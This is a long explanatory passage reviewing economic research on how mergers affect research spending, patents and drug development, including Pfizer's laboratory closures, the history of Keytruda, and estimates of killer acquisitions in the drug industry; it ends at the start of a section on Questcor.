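Companies that did research seem to have kept doing it after buyouts. Hall cites a study by Frank Lichtenberg and Donald Siegel of 43 bought-out companies, in which those doing research increased their research intensity by about as much as other companies did. In a 2011 study of patents around 472 buyouts, Josh Lerner, Morten Sorensen and Per Strömberg found no evidence that innovation fell. Later patents cited the companies' new patents more often than their old ones, and the companies concentrated their patenting in the areas that mattered most to them. These findings are reassuring about the total amount of research, but companies may still have done less work outside their main areas. Investors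 also choose which companies to buy, so the findings may not apply to a company whose research needs large sums for many years before it earns anything.

### The buyer's budget and the target's

Hall treated the merged company as one unit, as did Hitt and colleagues. Florian Szücs studied buyers and targets separately. His sample contains 265 buyers and 133 targets, from 25 countries and 38 industries, whose mergers were reported to the American or European competition authorities between 1990 and 2009. Most of the deals were large. He used three methods to match the companies with similar ones that had not merged, and followed them for up to six years.

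The table shows the results of one method from the 2011 draft. Each figure is the difference from the matched companies, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a result that would occur less than 5% of the time if mergers had no effect.

| Years after the merger | Growth of buyer's research spending | Growth of target's research spending | Buyer's research intensity | Target's research intensity |
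|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.3 | −8.5* | −1.1 | −1.9 |
| 2 | −1.4 | −10.0* | −2.6* | −4.4 |
| 3 | −3.2 | −7.6* | −2.8* | −4.5 |
| 4 | −2.7 | −8.3* | −3.4* | −6.0* |
| 5 | −8.9* | −4.2* | −3.8* | −6.2* |
| 6 | −3.6 | −3.7 | −4.8* | −7.0* |

The targets' spending grew much more slowly than the matched companies' for five years. If the matched companies' budgets grew by 10% a year, these differences would leave the target's budget about 30% lower after five years than it would otherwise have been. The average target's spending still grew, but its annual growth fell from more than 10% before the merger to about 1% two years after it, then partly recovered.

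Buyers' research intensity fell steadily, while their research spending grew at close to the normal rate for several years. Szücs first interpreted the falling intensity as a sign that buyers had less incentive to innovate, but the published paper, *M&A and R&D* (2014), attributes it to a sharp increase in sales, which needn't involve cancelling any research.

*Do Mergers and Acquisitions Promote R&D?* found the same pattern in the European technology sector. Research intensity fell at both buyers and targets, but the amount spent rose at buyers and fell at targets. Some of the target's research may therefore have moved to the buyer. The same figures could also result from an accounting change, if a target's laboratory were recorded under the parent company while the same people kept working there.

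Szücs's results for targets also leave out companies that buyers absorbed completely, because he could follow a target only if it remained a separate company after the deal. The targets he did follow started with very high research intensity, about 12% of sales after matching, compared with 8% to 10% for the companies he matched them with. These differences were not statistically significant, but with only 133 targets, a test could easily miss a real one. If buyers choose companies when their research spending is unusually high, some of the later fall would probably have happened without the merger.

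The prices buyers pay suggest that they value a target's research. In Hall's 1988 study, the stock market valued a dollar of a target's accumulated research at about half as much as a dollar of its ordinary assets in the year before the deal, while buyers paid about two-thirds as much for it as for ordinary assets. The difference was small compared with the margin of error, but it gives no sign that buyers thought the laboratories were wasteful. Still, a buyer can want the results of past research without wanting to fund more.

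### Patents after a merger

Budgets don't show whether the research produced anything. Seru examined this more directly by comparing completed mergers with abandoned ones. Targets bought in diversifying mergers, where the buyer was in a different line of business, later produced fewer innovations than targets whose mergers had failed. Their patents were also less novel. This was mainly because the inventors who stayed became less productive, rather than because others left.

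The decline was larger when the buyer had a more active internal capital market, meaning its head office moved more money between divisions. One explanation is that scientists have less reason to pursue an unusual idea if the head office may give their budget to another division before the idea has produced anything. Seru also found that conglomerates with more novel research tended to let their divisions control their own research budgets. This fits the explanation, although conglomerates that already had good laboratories may have been more willing to give them that control.

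Hitt and colleagues' earlier results also pointed to diversification. About two-thirds of the acquisitions in their sample were outside the buyer's main industry, and these predicted fewer patents relative to sales. When they accounted for how diversified the whole company was, acquisitions themselves no longer predicted a fall. But they had this information for fewer than half of their observations.

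Some of the lost work may have continued elsewhere. In Seru's study, buyers moved research outside the company after the merger, into alliances and joint ventures, which the target's patents would not capture. Koh, Wang and You (2020) repeated the comparison with abandoned mergers and also found that acquired companies became less innovative, but the amount of innovation per dollar of research increased after mergers. They also found that conglomerates produced more innovation per dollar than companies with a single business, although they spent less on research. This was especially true when their divisions used related technologies or when senior executives coordinated the research.

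These results are compatible. A merged company can stop a target's weaker projects and get more from the remaining budget, even though the target's own inventors produce less. Whether total innovation rises depends on how much the company cuts. If it spends 20% less and produces 10% more per dollar, it produces 12% less overall.

The newest large study, *Acquisitions and their effect on start-up innovation* (Berger, Calligaris and colleagues, 2025), found that start-ups produced fewer patents after they were acquired, and that buyers' patents did not rise to make up for this. It used OECD data on companies in 60 countries from 2001 to 2021. The start-ups were highly innovative before they were bought, and they were often in the same industry and country as the buyer and worked on similar technology.

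That makes it harder to explain the fall as research moving to the buyer, but doesn't rule it out. The buyer may keep more of the start-up's later work secret, or have the start-up's staff develop an existing idea into a product. Buyers may also choose start-ups soon after their best idea, when patenting would have slowed anyway. If these explanations don't account for most of the fall, the acquisitions reduced total innovation, at least as far as patents can measure it.

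### When research has grown after a merger

In some studies, acquired companies did more research after the deal. Szücs's 2011 draft cites Olivier Bertrand's study of 123 French companies bought by foreign ones, in which the acquired companies' research budgets were significantly higher three years later. In a 2012 study of Spanish manufacturers between 1990 and 2006, Maria Guadalupe, Olga Kuzmina and Catherine Thomas found that companies bought by foreign multinationals introduced more new products and processes. The multinationals tended to buy companies that were already among the most productive, which would have exaggerated the benefit of foreign ownership in a simple comparison, but the result held after the researchers adjusted for this.

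The Spanish study linked much of this to exports. A foreign parent often has a sales network abroad, so a Spanish factory can sell more, which makes each cost-saving improvement worth more to it. But much of the innovation in the study consisted of adopting new machines, foreign technology and better ways of organizing work. These changes made the factories more productive but didn't necessarily require long-term research.

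The effect of a merger on research may also depend on how much the two companies' technologies overlap. In *The Impact of M&A on the R&D Process*, Cassiman, Colombo and colleagues (2003) studied 31 mergers and distinguished overlap in technology from overlap in markets. Companies with complementary technologies, where each knew something the other needed, increased their research after merging, while companies that had been doing much the same research reduced it. The size of these effects is uncertain because the study covered only 31 mergers, but the difference fits the theory that merged companies gain from sharing knowledge and may drop duplicated research.

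Desyllas and Hughes (2009) looked at a much larger group, 2,624 acquisitions by American high-tech companies. The buyers' research intensity fell in the year after the deal but rose again by the third year, and their research productivity did not change significantly. Mergers between companies with related technologies turned out better than those between companies with very different ones. This does not necessarily contradict Cassiman and colleagues' finding, because "related" technologies need not be identical. A company probably gains most from a partner whose work it can understand but has not already done itself.

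The strongest evidence for this comes from Jan Bena and Kai Li's 2014 study of American mergers and patents from 1984 to 2006. Companies were more likely to merge if their technologies overlapped, but this tendency was weaker if they also sold competing products. Buyers whose technology was already linked to the target's produced more patents after the deal. This does not conflict with Seru's finding that targets in diversifying mergers produced fewer patents, because Bena and Li mainly follow buyers and the two studies cover largely different kinds of merger.

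It may also matter whether the target is private or listed on a stock exchange. The American think tank ITIF (2026) summarized a study that paired 1,153 purchases of private companies with purchases of listed companies by similar buyers. The purchases of private companies led to 15.3% more patents and 8.3% more citations than the purchases of listed ones. ITIF suggests that this may weaken the argument that large companies buy small ones to suppress competition. But the study compares the two groups of acquisitions only with each other. Innovation could have fallen after both, but less when the target was private, so the percentages don't show that selling a private company is better for its research than leaving it independent.

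### Consolidation in hard disk drives

Suitable comparison companies are hard to find when almost every company in an industry merges or has to respond to a merger. Mitsuru Igami and Kosuke Uetake faced this problem in their 2020 study of the hard disk drive industry, where the number of manufacturers fell from about a dozen to three over twenty years.

Igami and Uetake built a mathematical model of the industry instead of looking for a comparison group. In each period, a company in the model can invest in better technology, offer to buy a rival, leave the industry or carry on as before. When choosing, it considers what its rivals may do later. Igami and Uetake set the model's parameters to match what the real companies had done, then used the model to estimate what would have happened under different merger rules.

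They found that companies had much less reason to innovate when there were very few of them, but once there were several, adding another made little difference. A merger that reduces ten companies to nine would therefore matter less than one that reduces three to two.

In the model, strict rules against mergers also made companies in a declining industry less willing to stay and invest, because they value the chance to sell themselves to a rival. Igami and Uetake concluded that blocking mergers once three or fewer companies remained was roughly the right balance. This conclusion depends on how well the model represents what companies would have done under rules that never existed. Hard disks were also an established product with a falling number of makers, so the threshold of three may be wrong for a young industry that new companies are still entering.

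## What happened to drug research when large drug makers merged?

Most studies find that research spending and patents fell after large drug makers merged, and that patents fell further than spending. The main exception found that large merged companies changed their research no more than similar companies that stayed independent. It is less clear whether the mergers also led to fewer new medicines.

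Comparison companies are easier to find in the drug industry than in the hard disk industry, because between 30 and 50 large drug makers existed in most years of the 1990s and only a few merged in any one year. Drug projects also leave unusually good records. Scientists screen compounds in the laboratory and in animals, and on average one in 5,000 to 10,000 passes. The company usually applies for a patent at that point, before anyone has taken the drug, because a rival may soon discover the same compound. Clinical trials follow in three phases: Phase I tests safety in a small number of people, Phase II tests for a benefit in patients, and Phase III measures benefits and side effects in a much larger group. Public registers name the drug, the disease and the sponsor of most trials, so outsiders can see when a project stalls or moves to another company.

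Records are most limited for the earliest stage of research. Ornaghi and Cassi report in *Acquisitions, inventors’ turnover, and innovation* (2026) that major drug companies spend only 15% to 30% of their research budgets before human trials begin. A company could therefore halve its laboratory research and its total research spending would fall by only 7.5% to 15%. Patents provide more information about this stage than budgets do.

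### Spending and patents at the merged companies

The most reassuring result comes from Danzon and colleagues, who compared companies that merged with companies that were about as likely to merge but didn't. Among large firms, research spending, sales and staff changed by similar amounts in both groups. Small firms that merged increased their research more slowly than small firms that didn't, possibly because combining the two businesses used up cash.

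*Mergers and innovation in big pharma* (Ornaghi, 2009) found that large merged companies did worse than other large drug makers. The study covers 27 mergers between 1988 and 2004, including Glaxo's purchase of Wellcome, the merger of Ciba and Sandoz that formed Novartis, and Pfizer's purchase of Warner-Lambert. A 2006 draft, *Mergers and Innovation*, lists them all. Ornaghi combined the buyer's and target's figures from before each deal, then compared the merged company's growth with that of other large drug makers.

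The table below shows the draft's estimates. Each yearly figure is the approximate gap in annual growth between merged companies and the others, in percentage points. The last row adds up these gaps to show how far a merged company would have fallen behind.

| | Research spending | Patents | Sales | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the merger | −5.1 | −16.7 | −1.6 | −3.9 |
| One year later | −3.8 | +6.4 | −3.2 | −8.3 |
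| Two years later | −6.0 | −12.8 | −4.2 | −7.5 |
| Three years later | −7.6 | −31.0 | −6.4 | −3.6 |
| Total gap by then | −20% | −42% | −14% | −21% |

Research spending fell steadily, and by more than sales. The patent figures are much less reliable because they vary widely from year to year and the records end in 2002, when most recent applications were still awaiting a decision. Ornaghi and Cassi describe the published results as a 5% to 10% fall in research spending and a 10% to 20% fall in patents. These are probably yearly effects, since the draft's yearly estimates for spending are similar.

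Ornaghi suggests that Danzon and colleagues may have found no such fall because they measured changes only from the first year after a merger onwards, and so would have missed any immediate cuts. This can't be the whole explanation, because in Ornaghi's draft more than half of the fall in spending came in the second and third years, which both studies cover. The choice of comparison companies may matter too. The draft compared merged companies with all the large drug makers that had not merged, although the published paper reached the same conclusion with a comparison group selected by propensity score.

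*How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) found larger effects in Europe. It also used propensity scores, and it covered 65 mergers between drug companies from 1991 to 2007. According to Ornaghi and Cassi's summary of the results, merged companies cut research spending by around 20% and produced about 30% fewer patents.

When patenting fell after a merger, the lost work did not generally reappear elsewhere. Ornaghi and Cassi followed individual inventors at companies bought in 513 deals between 1988 and 2015, and matched each one with an inventor who had a similar record at a company that had not been bought. Inventors who moved to another laboratory after an acquisition later produced about two fewer patents than their matches, a drop of 30%. Those who stayed produced nearly one fewer. Others stopped patenting altogether, a loss of about two patents each. The results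 were similar for large and small deals.

This is strong evidence of a loss at the laboratory stage, but an inventor who disappears from the patent records may have retired or moved to work that doesn't lead to patents. Matching also can't account for problems that only the company's managers knew about.

### Similar research programmes

Companies tend to merge with others that do similar research. Ornaghi measured similarity by how much two companies patented the same types of compound. The correlation averaged 0.30 for companies that merged and 0.22 for other possible pairs. Ornaghi also found that research spending and patents fell more after mergers between companies with more similar technology, although managers may expect similar companies to learn more from each other.

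The draft's calculation probably exaggerates the effect of similarity. It gives companies that did not merge a similarity of zero, so some of the apparent effect may come from merging itself. Still, the pattern agrees with Cassiman and colleagues' smaller study of overlapping technology.

Ornaghi also tested whether the companies had combined their knowledge. If they had, the merged company's best patents should often have built on earlier work from both sides. But patents that built on both companies' work received no more citations from later patents than those that built on neither's. The margin of error was very wide, so this is weak evidence about whether the occasional merger produced an important joint discovery.

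Some of the lost research may have been duplicated work that the merged company no longer needed. But the economists William Comanor and Frederic Scherer argue that merged drug companies often cancel projects that managers wrongly regard as duplicates. Comanor and Scherer called their conclusions "suggestive rather than definitive", as Haucap (2017) notes in *Merger Effects on Innovation*.

### What the rivals did

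Most surprisingly, Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale found that research spending and patents also fell at the merged companies' rivals, by more than 20% within four years, according to a summary of the work in Fierce Pharma. Federico and colleagues' model predicts the opposite, that rivals do more research after a merger.

Suppose the merging companies spend 40 on research in some field and their rivals spend 60. If both groups cut spending by 20%, the field loses 20, of which 12 comes from the rivals. A study of the merged companies alone would count only the other 8. If the study used the rivals as its comparison group, the merger would appear to have had no effect, because both groups cut spending by the same proportion. This may help explain the result from Danzon and colleagues.

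If the merged company slows down, rivals are less likely to lose the race to a new drug, so they can cut back too. Or they might give up because the merged company is too far ahead. Ornaghi found some support for rivals giving up. Patents that both merging companies had been citing received about 13% fewer citations from later patents than expected without the merger. But the count includes citations by the merged company itself, so its own cuts could have caused some of the fall.

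Share price reactions fit better with a general easing of competition. In *Evaluating Mergers in the Presence of Dynamic Competition Using Impacts on Rivals*, Filson, Olfati and Radoniqi found that the more rivals' shares gained in response to a large drug merger, the lower the merged company's research intensity tended to be afterwards. Investors would bid up rivals' shares if they expected the merged company to compete less hard.

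Mergers and research cuts could also have a common cause. If a field of medicine runs out of promising ideas, some of its companies may merge and all of them may cut research. In the 2016 version of the European study, Haucap and Stiebale tried to rule this out with an instrumental variable, something that makes a merger more likely but shouldn't affect research in any other way. They still found the fall in research, which was concentrated in markets where companies did a lot of research and differed widely from one another.

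Even so, Haucap does not think regulators should presume that mergers reduce innovation. He worries more about a merger that leaves two companies in a research-intensive market than about one that leaves four. A single deal between large drug makers can leave two companies in the market for one disease and four in the market for another. Six years later, in *Non-price Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions*, Haucap and Stiebale (2023) reported that most studies of completed mergers had found large negative effects on innovation.

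### Advantages of size

Large companies are likely to be better at some parts of drug research. Rebecca Henderson and Iain Cockburn studied companies' internal records and found in 1996 that larger research programmes were more productive, partly because knowledge from one project helped others. Large companies can also pay for big clinical trials. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, accepted this advantage in an article for The Independent. But he argued that mergers especially harm early research, because companies put programmes on hold while deciding what to keep, and top researchers leave in the meantime.

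The newest evidence for an advantage comes from drug launches. In *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions*, Al-Chanati, Cattivelli and colleagues (2025) found that a small company's projects were more likely to reach the market if its buyer was large than if its buyer was also small. They attribute this to the large buyers' resources and experience, but large buyers may also be able to outbid others for the most promising projects. The researchers work for Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that supplies experts for merger cases, so independent confirmation would be useful.

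A large company buying a small one is also different from two large companies merging. The small company may lack a sales force and the money for Phase III trials. Two large companies usually have both already, so merging doesn't give either one something it badly lacked.

Bonaime and Wang found that drug mergers led to more innovation in manufacturing and labelling, such as approval to use an existing drug in new ways, but not to more approvals of new drugs. They could measure this well because American drug codes identify each product's exact ingredients and dose. Counting all regulatory approvals alike would have hidden the difference. Their result suggests that a merged company may get more from its existing drugs without discovering more new ones.

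### Pfizer's laboratories

Pfizer is the best-known example of a company that grew by merging and then closed laboratories. It bought Warner-Lambert in 2000 for about $87 billion, agreed to buy Pharmacia in 2002 for about $60 billion, and bought Wyeth in 2009 for $68 billion.

Warner-Lambert owned a research centre in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where chemists had discovered Lipitor, a cholesterol drug that became the world's best-selling medicine. Pfizer, which already helped to sell Lipitor, bought Warner-Lambert largely to own the drug outright. In January 2007, Pfizer announced that it would close the Ann Arbor site, which employed about 2,100 people. Ornaghi and Cassi cite Pfizer's closures in Michigan and Illinois as examples of what happens after an acquisition.

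The merger gave Pfizer more laboratories than it would otherwise have had, but a failed drug probably had more influence on when it closed the one in Ann Arbor. Pfizer kept that laboratory for almost seven years after buying Warner-Lambert. In December 2006, it had to abandon torcetrapib, the heart drug it hoped would replace Lipitor, because patients taking it were more likely to die. The closure came the following month, as part of much larger cuts.

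Pfizer reorganized much faster after it bought Wyeth. The two companies had 20 research sites between them. Pfizer planned to keep five main sites and nine smaller specialized units, and to cut its laboratory space by 35%, Pharmafile reported in *Newly-merged Pfizer unveils streamlined R&D operations*. Martin Mackay, one of Pfizer's research presidents, told reporters, "In less than a month, we have made complex business decisions", and added that the company was still analysing the combined portfolio of projects. Pfizer had therefore chosen which laboratories to keep before it finished choosing which research to continue.

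One of the five main sites was in Sandwich, in south-east England. Pfizer had run it since the 1950s, and its scientists had discovered Viagra there. In February 2011, just over a year after the reorganization, Pfizer announced that it would leave Sandwich, where it employed about 2,400 people. It planned to abandon the site's research on allergies and respiratory diseases. Pfizer also cut its 2012 research budget to between $6.5 billion and $7 billion, from an earlier target of $8 billion to $8.5 billion, according to Scientific American.

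A study of only the laboratories Pfizer had bought would leave out Sandwich. But the fact that Sandwich closed after Pfizer bought Wyeth doesn't show that the purchase caused the closure.

John LaMattina, who led Pfizer's research for five years until 2007, called the effect of mergers on research "devastating" in a 2011 article in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*. Pharmafile's summary, *Mergers and spending cuts damaging drug research*, reports that he blamed the industry's poor productivity on large mergers and the budget cuts that came with them, rather than on harder science or stricter regulation. LaMattina saw several of these mergers from the inside, so his account of the disruption deserves weight. But he was also responsible for Pfizer's laboratories during some of its disappointing years, and blaming mergers reflects better on the people who ran research than blaming their choice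 of projects.

### Patent expiry and falling productivity

Even without mergers, Pfizer would have faced pressure to cut research. Its drug Lipitor earned more than $10 billion a year, and generic copies were due to reach the American market in November 2011. Losing sales to generics had become more serious because their share of American prescriptions had risen from 30% in 1990 to more than 70% by 2009. Without Wyeth's products, Pfizer might have had to cut its own laboratories even more.

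Drug research was becoming less productive long before the largest mergers, so they can't be the only cause. Munos (2009) examined about 1,200 new drugs approved in the United States since 1950 and found that companies had produced them at an essentially constant rate while research spending grew enormously, so each new drug cost more and more. LaMattina's comparison with the 1990s, which PharmaTimes' *Mergers have ‘devastating’ effect on pharma R&D* (2011) describes, is also less reliable because the FDA cleared a backlog of applications in the middle of that decade, which made some years look unusually productive.

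Comparing merged companies with independent ones largely controls for the general fall in productivity, but not for expiring patents, which are one reason large drug makers merge.

Sales and staff fell at the merged companies in Ornaghi's draft study, but Ornaghi does not attribute those falls to the mergers, because expiring patents might have caused them anyway. The case that mergers affected research is stronger, because the merging companies did not seem to have weak research programmes beforehand. A year before merging, buyers spent 13.4% of sales on research and targets spent 13.9%, compared with 13.0% at other companies, and the differences were not statistically significant.

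Ornaghi then adjusted for each company's stock market value relative to its sales. Investors know when patents expire, so a company about to lose an important one should already have a lower value. The adjustment increased the estimated gap in research spending after three years from about 20% to about 25%, which makes patent expiry less likely to be the main explanation. The adjustment doesn't rule out problems that only managers knew about, and it used a smaller sample.

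### Pembrolizumab

The cancer drug pembrolizumab, sold as Keytruda, was almost abandoned after two acquisitions and later became the world's best-selling medicine. Gregory Carven, Hans van Eenennaam and John Dulos were among its inventors at Organon, a Dutch drug maker. Their antibody blocks PD-1, a molecule on immune cells that restrains the immune response, which can free the immune system to attack a tumour.

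The antibody came from mice, and a patient's immune system might have rejected it. From 2006, Organon worked with a British medical research charity, now called LifeArc, to make it more like a human antibody. According to LifeArc's *Keytruda®*, many people were sceptical of the field at the time because attempts to turn the immune system against cancer had failed for years. Organon still gave the project high priority.

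The American company Schering-Plough bought Organon in 2007, and Merck & Co. bought Schering-Plough in 2009. Both buyers gave the antibody low priority. In early 2010, Merck stopped developing it and prepared to license it to another company.

Later that year, rival drug maker Bristol-Myers Squibb published trial results for ipilimumab, which releases a different brake on the immune system. Patients with advanced melanoma, a skin cancer, lived longer when they took it. Bristol-Myers Squibb also had promising early results for its own antibody against PD-1. Merck restarted its project, and by the end of 2010 it had applied for permission to begin human trials.

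Development then moved very quickly. Eric Rubin, a Merck research executive, pointed out in Scrip's *Merck's Keytruda* that less than four years passed between the first human study and approval. AJMC reported that the FDA approved the drug in September 2014 for some patients with advanced melanoma, after a study of 173 patients. The project that Merck had tried to give away needed no further invention. According to LifeArc, the approved antibody had exactly the same sequence as the one it had made with Organon.

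Keytruda's history can be read as evidence for mergers as well as against them. Citeline's *Keytruda And The Surprising Fruits Of M&A* treats the drug as a success for acquisitions. Merck could pay for large trials in many cancers at once, which Organon might not have managed alone. Bristol-Myers Squibb had itself obtained its two antibodies by buying a smaller company, Medarex, in 2009. Organon's owner wanted to leave the drug business, so it might not have kept funding the research steadily without a sale.

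Still, the case shows that a merged company can drop a valuable early project even when it has no rival product to protect. Merck had no successful cancer immunotherapy that the antibody would have displaced, so this was not a killer acquisition. The new owners had less confidence in the project than the people who started it. Managers could have made the same mistake without a merger, but two changes of owner in about two years meant that the project's researchers had to persuade new managers twice, before they had any evidence from patients.

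Its rescue depended on research outside Merck. If Merck and Bristol-Myers Squibb had been one company whose managers shared the same doubts, there might have been no trial results to change anyone's mind. A competitor can preserve an idea this way even without sharing its work.

Pembrolizumab is only one case, and people investigated its history because it succeeded, so it can't show how often this happens. Many other projects stopped after mergers, and most would probably have failed, as most early drug projects do. Some might have become important medicines, but nobody knows, because the trials that could have shown it never took place.

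## How often do companies buy projects in order to shut them down?

In a killer acquisition, the buyer stops a project because it might succeed, whereas Merck stopped work on pembrolizumab because its managers doubted the drug. The best-known estimate is that 5.3% to 7.4% of acquisitions in the drug industry are killer acquisitions. This estimate is indirect, and the data would also fit a share from almost zero to about 10%. There is no comparable estimate for technology companies, which discontinue most of the products they buy, but often for other reasons.

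The answer also depends on the definition of "killer acquisition." *Google's Hidden Empire* (2025) points out that some economists and competition lawyers use the term for buying a company to discontinue its product, while others use it for buying a competitor to remove a constraint on the buyer. The second meaning is broader because it includes cases where the buyer keeps selling the competitor's product at a higher price. The estimates for drugs use the narrower meaning.

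### The motive in numbers

Suppose a company earns 100 from an established drug, and a start-up owns a half-developed competing drug. Finishing the new drug would cost 50 and earn 60, so the project is worth 10 to the start-up. The competition would cut the established company's profit from 100 to 60. If the established company owned both drugs, it could set their prices together and earn 130.

| | Established company's profit | Start-up's profit | Total |
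|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up finishes the drug | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Established company buys the project and finishes it | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Established company buys the project and stops it | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The table leaves out the purchase price because it only moves money between the two companies. Once the established company owns the project, finishing it would cost 50 and bring in only an extra 30, so the company stops development. The replacement effect explains why the company would neglect the project, but it buys the project to avoid losing 40 to the start-up. Any price between 10 and 40 leaves both sides better off. An outside buyer with no drug to protect would pay no more than 10, so the established company can outbid it. Patients lose a new drug and the lower prices that competition would have brought.

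The motive disappears if the numbers change a little. If finishing the drug cost only 20, the established company would finish it, because it would still gain 30. If several similar drugs were already on sale, the newcomer would take customers from all of them, and an established company that stood to lose only 8 would not pay 10 to prevent it.

An established company also has less reason to shut a project down when its old drug's patent is about to expire, because cheap copies will soon destroy the profit that the purchase protects. Suppose the patent covers only the first quarter of the new drug's time on the market, and the copies don't affect what the new drug earns. Finishing the new drug then brings the company a quarter of 30 plus three-quarters of 60, or 52.5, which is slightly more than the cost.

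### Sixteen thousand drug projects

*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) models this motive formally and tests the model on 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies started between 1989 and 2010. The data come from Pharmaprojects, a commercial database that records events such as patent applications and clinical trials, and continues to track a drug when its owner changes. About 22% of the projects came from companies that were later bought.

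They counted a project as overlapping with the buyer's work if the buyer already had a product or project for the same disease that acted on the body in the same way. Two drugs for high blood pressure would overlap if both blocked calcium channels, but not if they used different mechanisms. Nearly a quarter of the acquired projects overlapped. The definition is deliberately narrow, to leave out drugs that doctors prescribe together. It probably also leaves out some real competitors, since drugs with different mechanisms can compete for the same patients. If buyers also shut down some of those projects, the study would understate the problem.

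Companies rarely announce that they have stopped a project. Only 14% of the projects had a reported termination, although earlier research suggests that more than 80% of drug projects fail. Cunningham and colleagues therefore recorded whether each project had any development event in a given year. They compared the change after an acquisition at overlapping projects with the change at other acquired projects and at projects that nobody bought. These are the yearly rates they used in their later calculations:

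| Type of project | Chance of a development event in a year |
|---|---|
| Not acquired | 19.9% |
| Acquired, no overlap with the buyer's drugs | 17.5% |
| Acquired, overlap with the buyer's drugs | 13.4% |

Overlapping projects were 4.1 percentage points, or 23.4%, less likely than other acquired projects to show any development in a year. Most of this gap came from projects that stopped immediately. About 86% of the overlapping projects never recorded another event after the purchase, compared with about 71% of the others. Most acquired projects therefore show no further development even when the buyer owns nothing similar, so counting every closure as a killer acquisition would greatly exaggerate the number.

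The 4.1-point gap is statistically significant, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from less than half a point to almost eight. It is also unclear when the slowdown began. Cunningham and colleagues found no significant difference between the two acquired groups in the three years before the purchase. But in the last of those years, the overlapping projects were already 4.0 points less active relative to the others, nearly as large a gap as the main result. The estimate for a single year is imprecise, so this may be chance.

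The model predicts that acquirers shut down more projects where competition is weak, and the data are consistent with this. In markets with few competing drugs, overlap reduced the yearly chance of development by 6.5 percentage points, or 36%. In markets with more competitors, it had no measurable effect. The difference between the two effects falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

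The evidence on patents is weaker. In one version of the analysis, overlapping projects did much worse when the buyer's own drug had more than five years of patent protection left. In another version, which adjusted for the drugs' ages in a simpler way, remaining patent life made almost no difference.

Companies were also more likely to buy projects that overlapped with their own. When Cunningham and colleagues compared the real buyers with randomly chosen companies, overlap made a purchase almost four times as likely. But large companies overlap with many projects simply because they have so many of their own. When the comparison companies had about as many projects as the buyers, the effect was about two-thirds smaller, though still clear.

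### How the 5.3% was calculated

No database records why a company bought a project, so Cunningham and colleagues worked backwards from the rates in the table. They assumed that purchases of overlapping projects come in two kinds. Killer acquisitions have no chance of further development, and ordinary purchases have the same 17.5% chance as acquired projects without overlap. If *n* is the share of killer acquisitions among the overlapping purchases, then:

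13.4% = *n* × 0% + (1 − *n*) × 17.5%

This gives an *n* of 23.4%. Overlapping projects made up 22.7% of all acquired projects, so killer acquisitions come to 5.3% of the total (23.4% of 22.7%). The higher figure, 7.4%, comes from assuming that the ordinary purchases would have been developed at a rate of 19.9%, the same as projects that nobody bought, which raises *n* to about 33%.

The 5.3% estimate is calculated correctly, but the margin of error for the 4.1-point gap means it could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 10%. A second method in the paper, based on projects that never recorded another event, implies about 3.4%.

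The paper also multiplies the percentages by 856 acquisitions to get 46 to 63 killer acquisitions a year. But 856 matches the number of acquired projects in the full database (52.5% of 1,630 a year), so the 46 to 63 are probably drug projects. The number of deals would then be smaller, because one deal can include several projects.

Cunningham and colleagues call their estimates conservative. Some buyers may let a project run for a while before they kill it, and a buyer with experience of similar drugs should be better than others at developing the ones it wants. Both would make the estimate too low. But the method also counts the whole shortfall in development as deliberate killing, so the estimate would be too high if buyers had any other reason to stop overlapping projects.

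If the overlapping projects had continued at the same rate as projects that nobody bought, about 13 more would have stayed in development each year, a 4.3% increase for the industry.

### Deals just below the reporting threshold

The most direct evidence of intent comes from the size of the deals. Companies in the United States must report large acquisitions to the government in advance, so that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the country's competition authorities, can review them. For drug start-ups, the threshold that usually matters was $200 million in 2000 and has changed every year since with the size of the economy. The lower threshold of $50 million normally doesn't apply to start-ups because they have too few assets and sales.

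Cunningham and colleagues looked at deals within 5% of the higher threshold. Purchases of companies with overlapping projects clustered just below it, while other purchases did not. Of the projects just below the threshold, 1.8% reached the market, compared with 9.1% of those just above. Cheaper projects might do worse anyway, so the researchers repeated the comparison around an invented threshold of $150 million, where companies had nothing to avoid, and found no significant difference.

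These groups are small. A launch rate of 1.8% would fit one launch among 56 projects, so two or three more launches would have closed much of the gap. The clustering suggests that buyers with competing drugs wanted to avoid a review. That is suspicious, but a company that fully intended to develop a drug might also prefer to avoid months of questions about buying a competitor.

### Other reasons to stop a project

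The gap was larger, at about 12 points, when the target had only one drug. It should have been smaller if buyers were choosing the best of several drugs and dropping the rest. Among the deals with a published price, buyers did not pay significantly less for companies with overlapping projects, which is evidence against the explanation that they were buying failing companies cheaply for whatever was still useful.

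Buyers with similar drugs may simply be better judges of which projects are weak, and this explanation is harder to rule out. A company that already works on a mechanism may recognize within weeks a weak project that another buyer would have continued for years. Cunningham and colleagues reply that such a buyer should also be better at avoiding weak projects. That is plausible when the target has only one drug, but less so when the buyer wanted something else the target owned. However, better judgement wouldn't explain why the cuts were concentrated in markets with little competition.

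Avoiding duplicated work is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from the killer motive, because the two overlap. In the example above, the established company stops the second drug because it would add 30 and cost 50, and its managers could truthfully describe this as avoiding duplication. The important question is how much patients lose. If the two drugs are nearly identical and other companies sell similar ones, stopping one saves its development cost and does patients little harm. But if this kind of duplication explained the shutdowns, buyers would have at least as much reason to stop drugs in crowded markets, where the study found no effect. The result on competition is therefore the best evidence against an innocent explanation, though it is not very precise.

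Cunningham and colleagues found little sign that buyers wanted the target's technology or staff more than its drug. After the deal, the buyers' new drugs were no more chemically similar to the acquired ones than their earlier drugs were, and their new patents cited the acquired drugs' patents no more often. Only 22% of the targets' inventors went to work for the buyer. Their average output fell from 4.6 patents in the five years before the deal to 3.2 in the five years after, while the average for those who moved elsewhere fell only from 4.4 to 4.1.

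These figures are evidence against the explanation that companies made the purchases to hire people. But if most of the inventors leave, a project may stop because nobody who understands it is still there. This would explain the main result only if a larger share of inventors left after overlapping purchases than after other purchases, and the study's figures on inventors don't separate the two kinds of purchase.

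### Questcor and Synacthen

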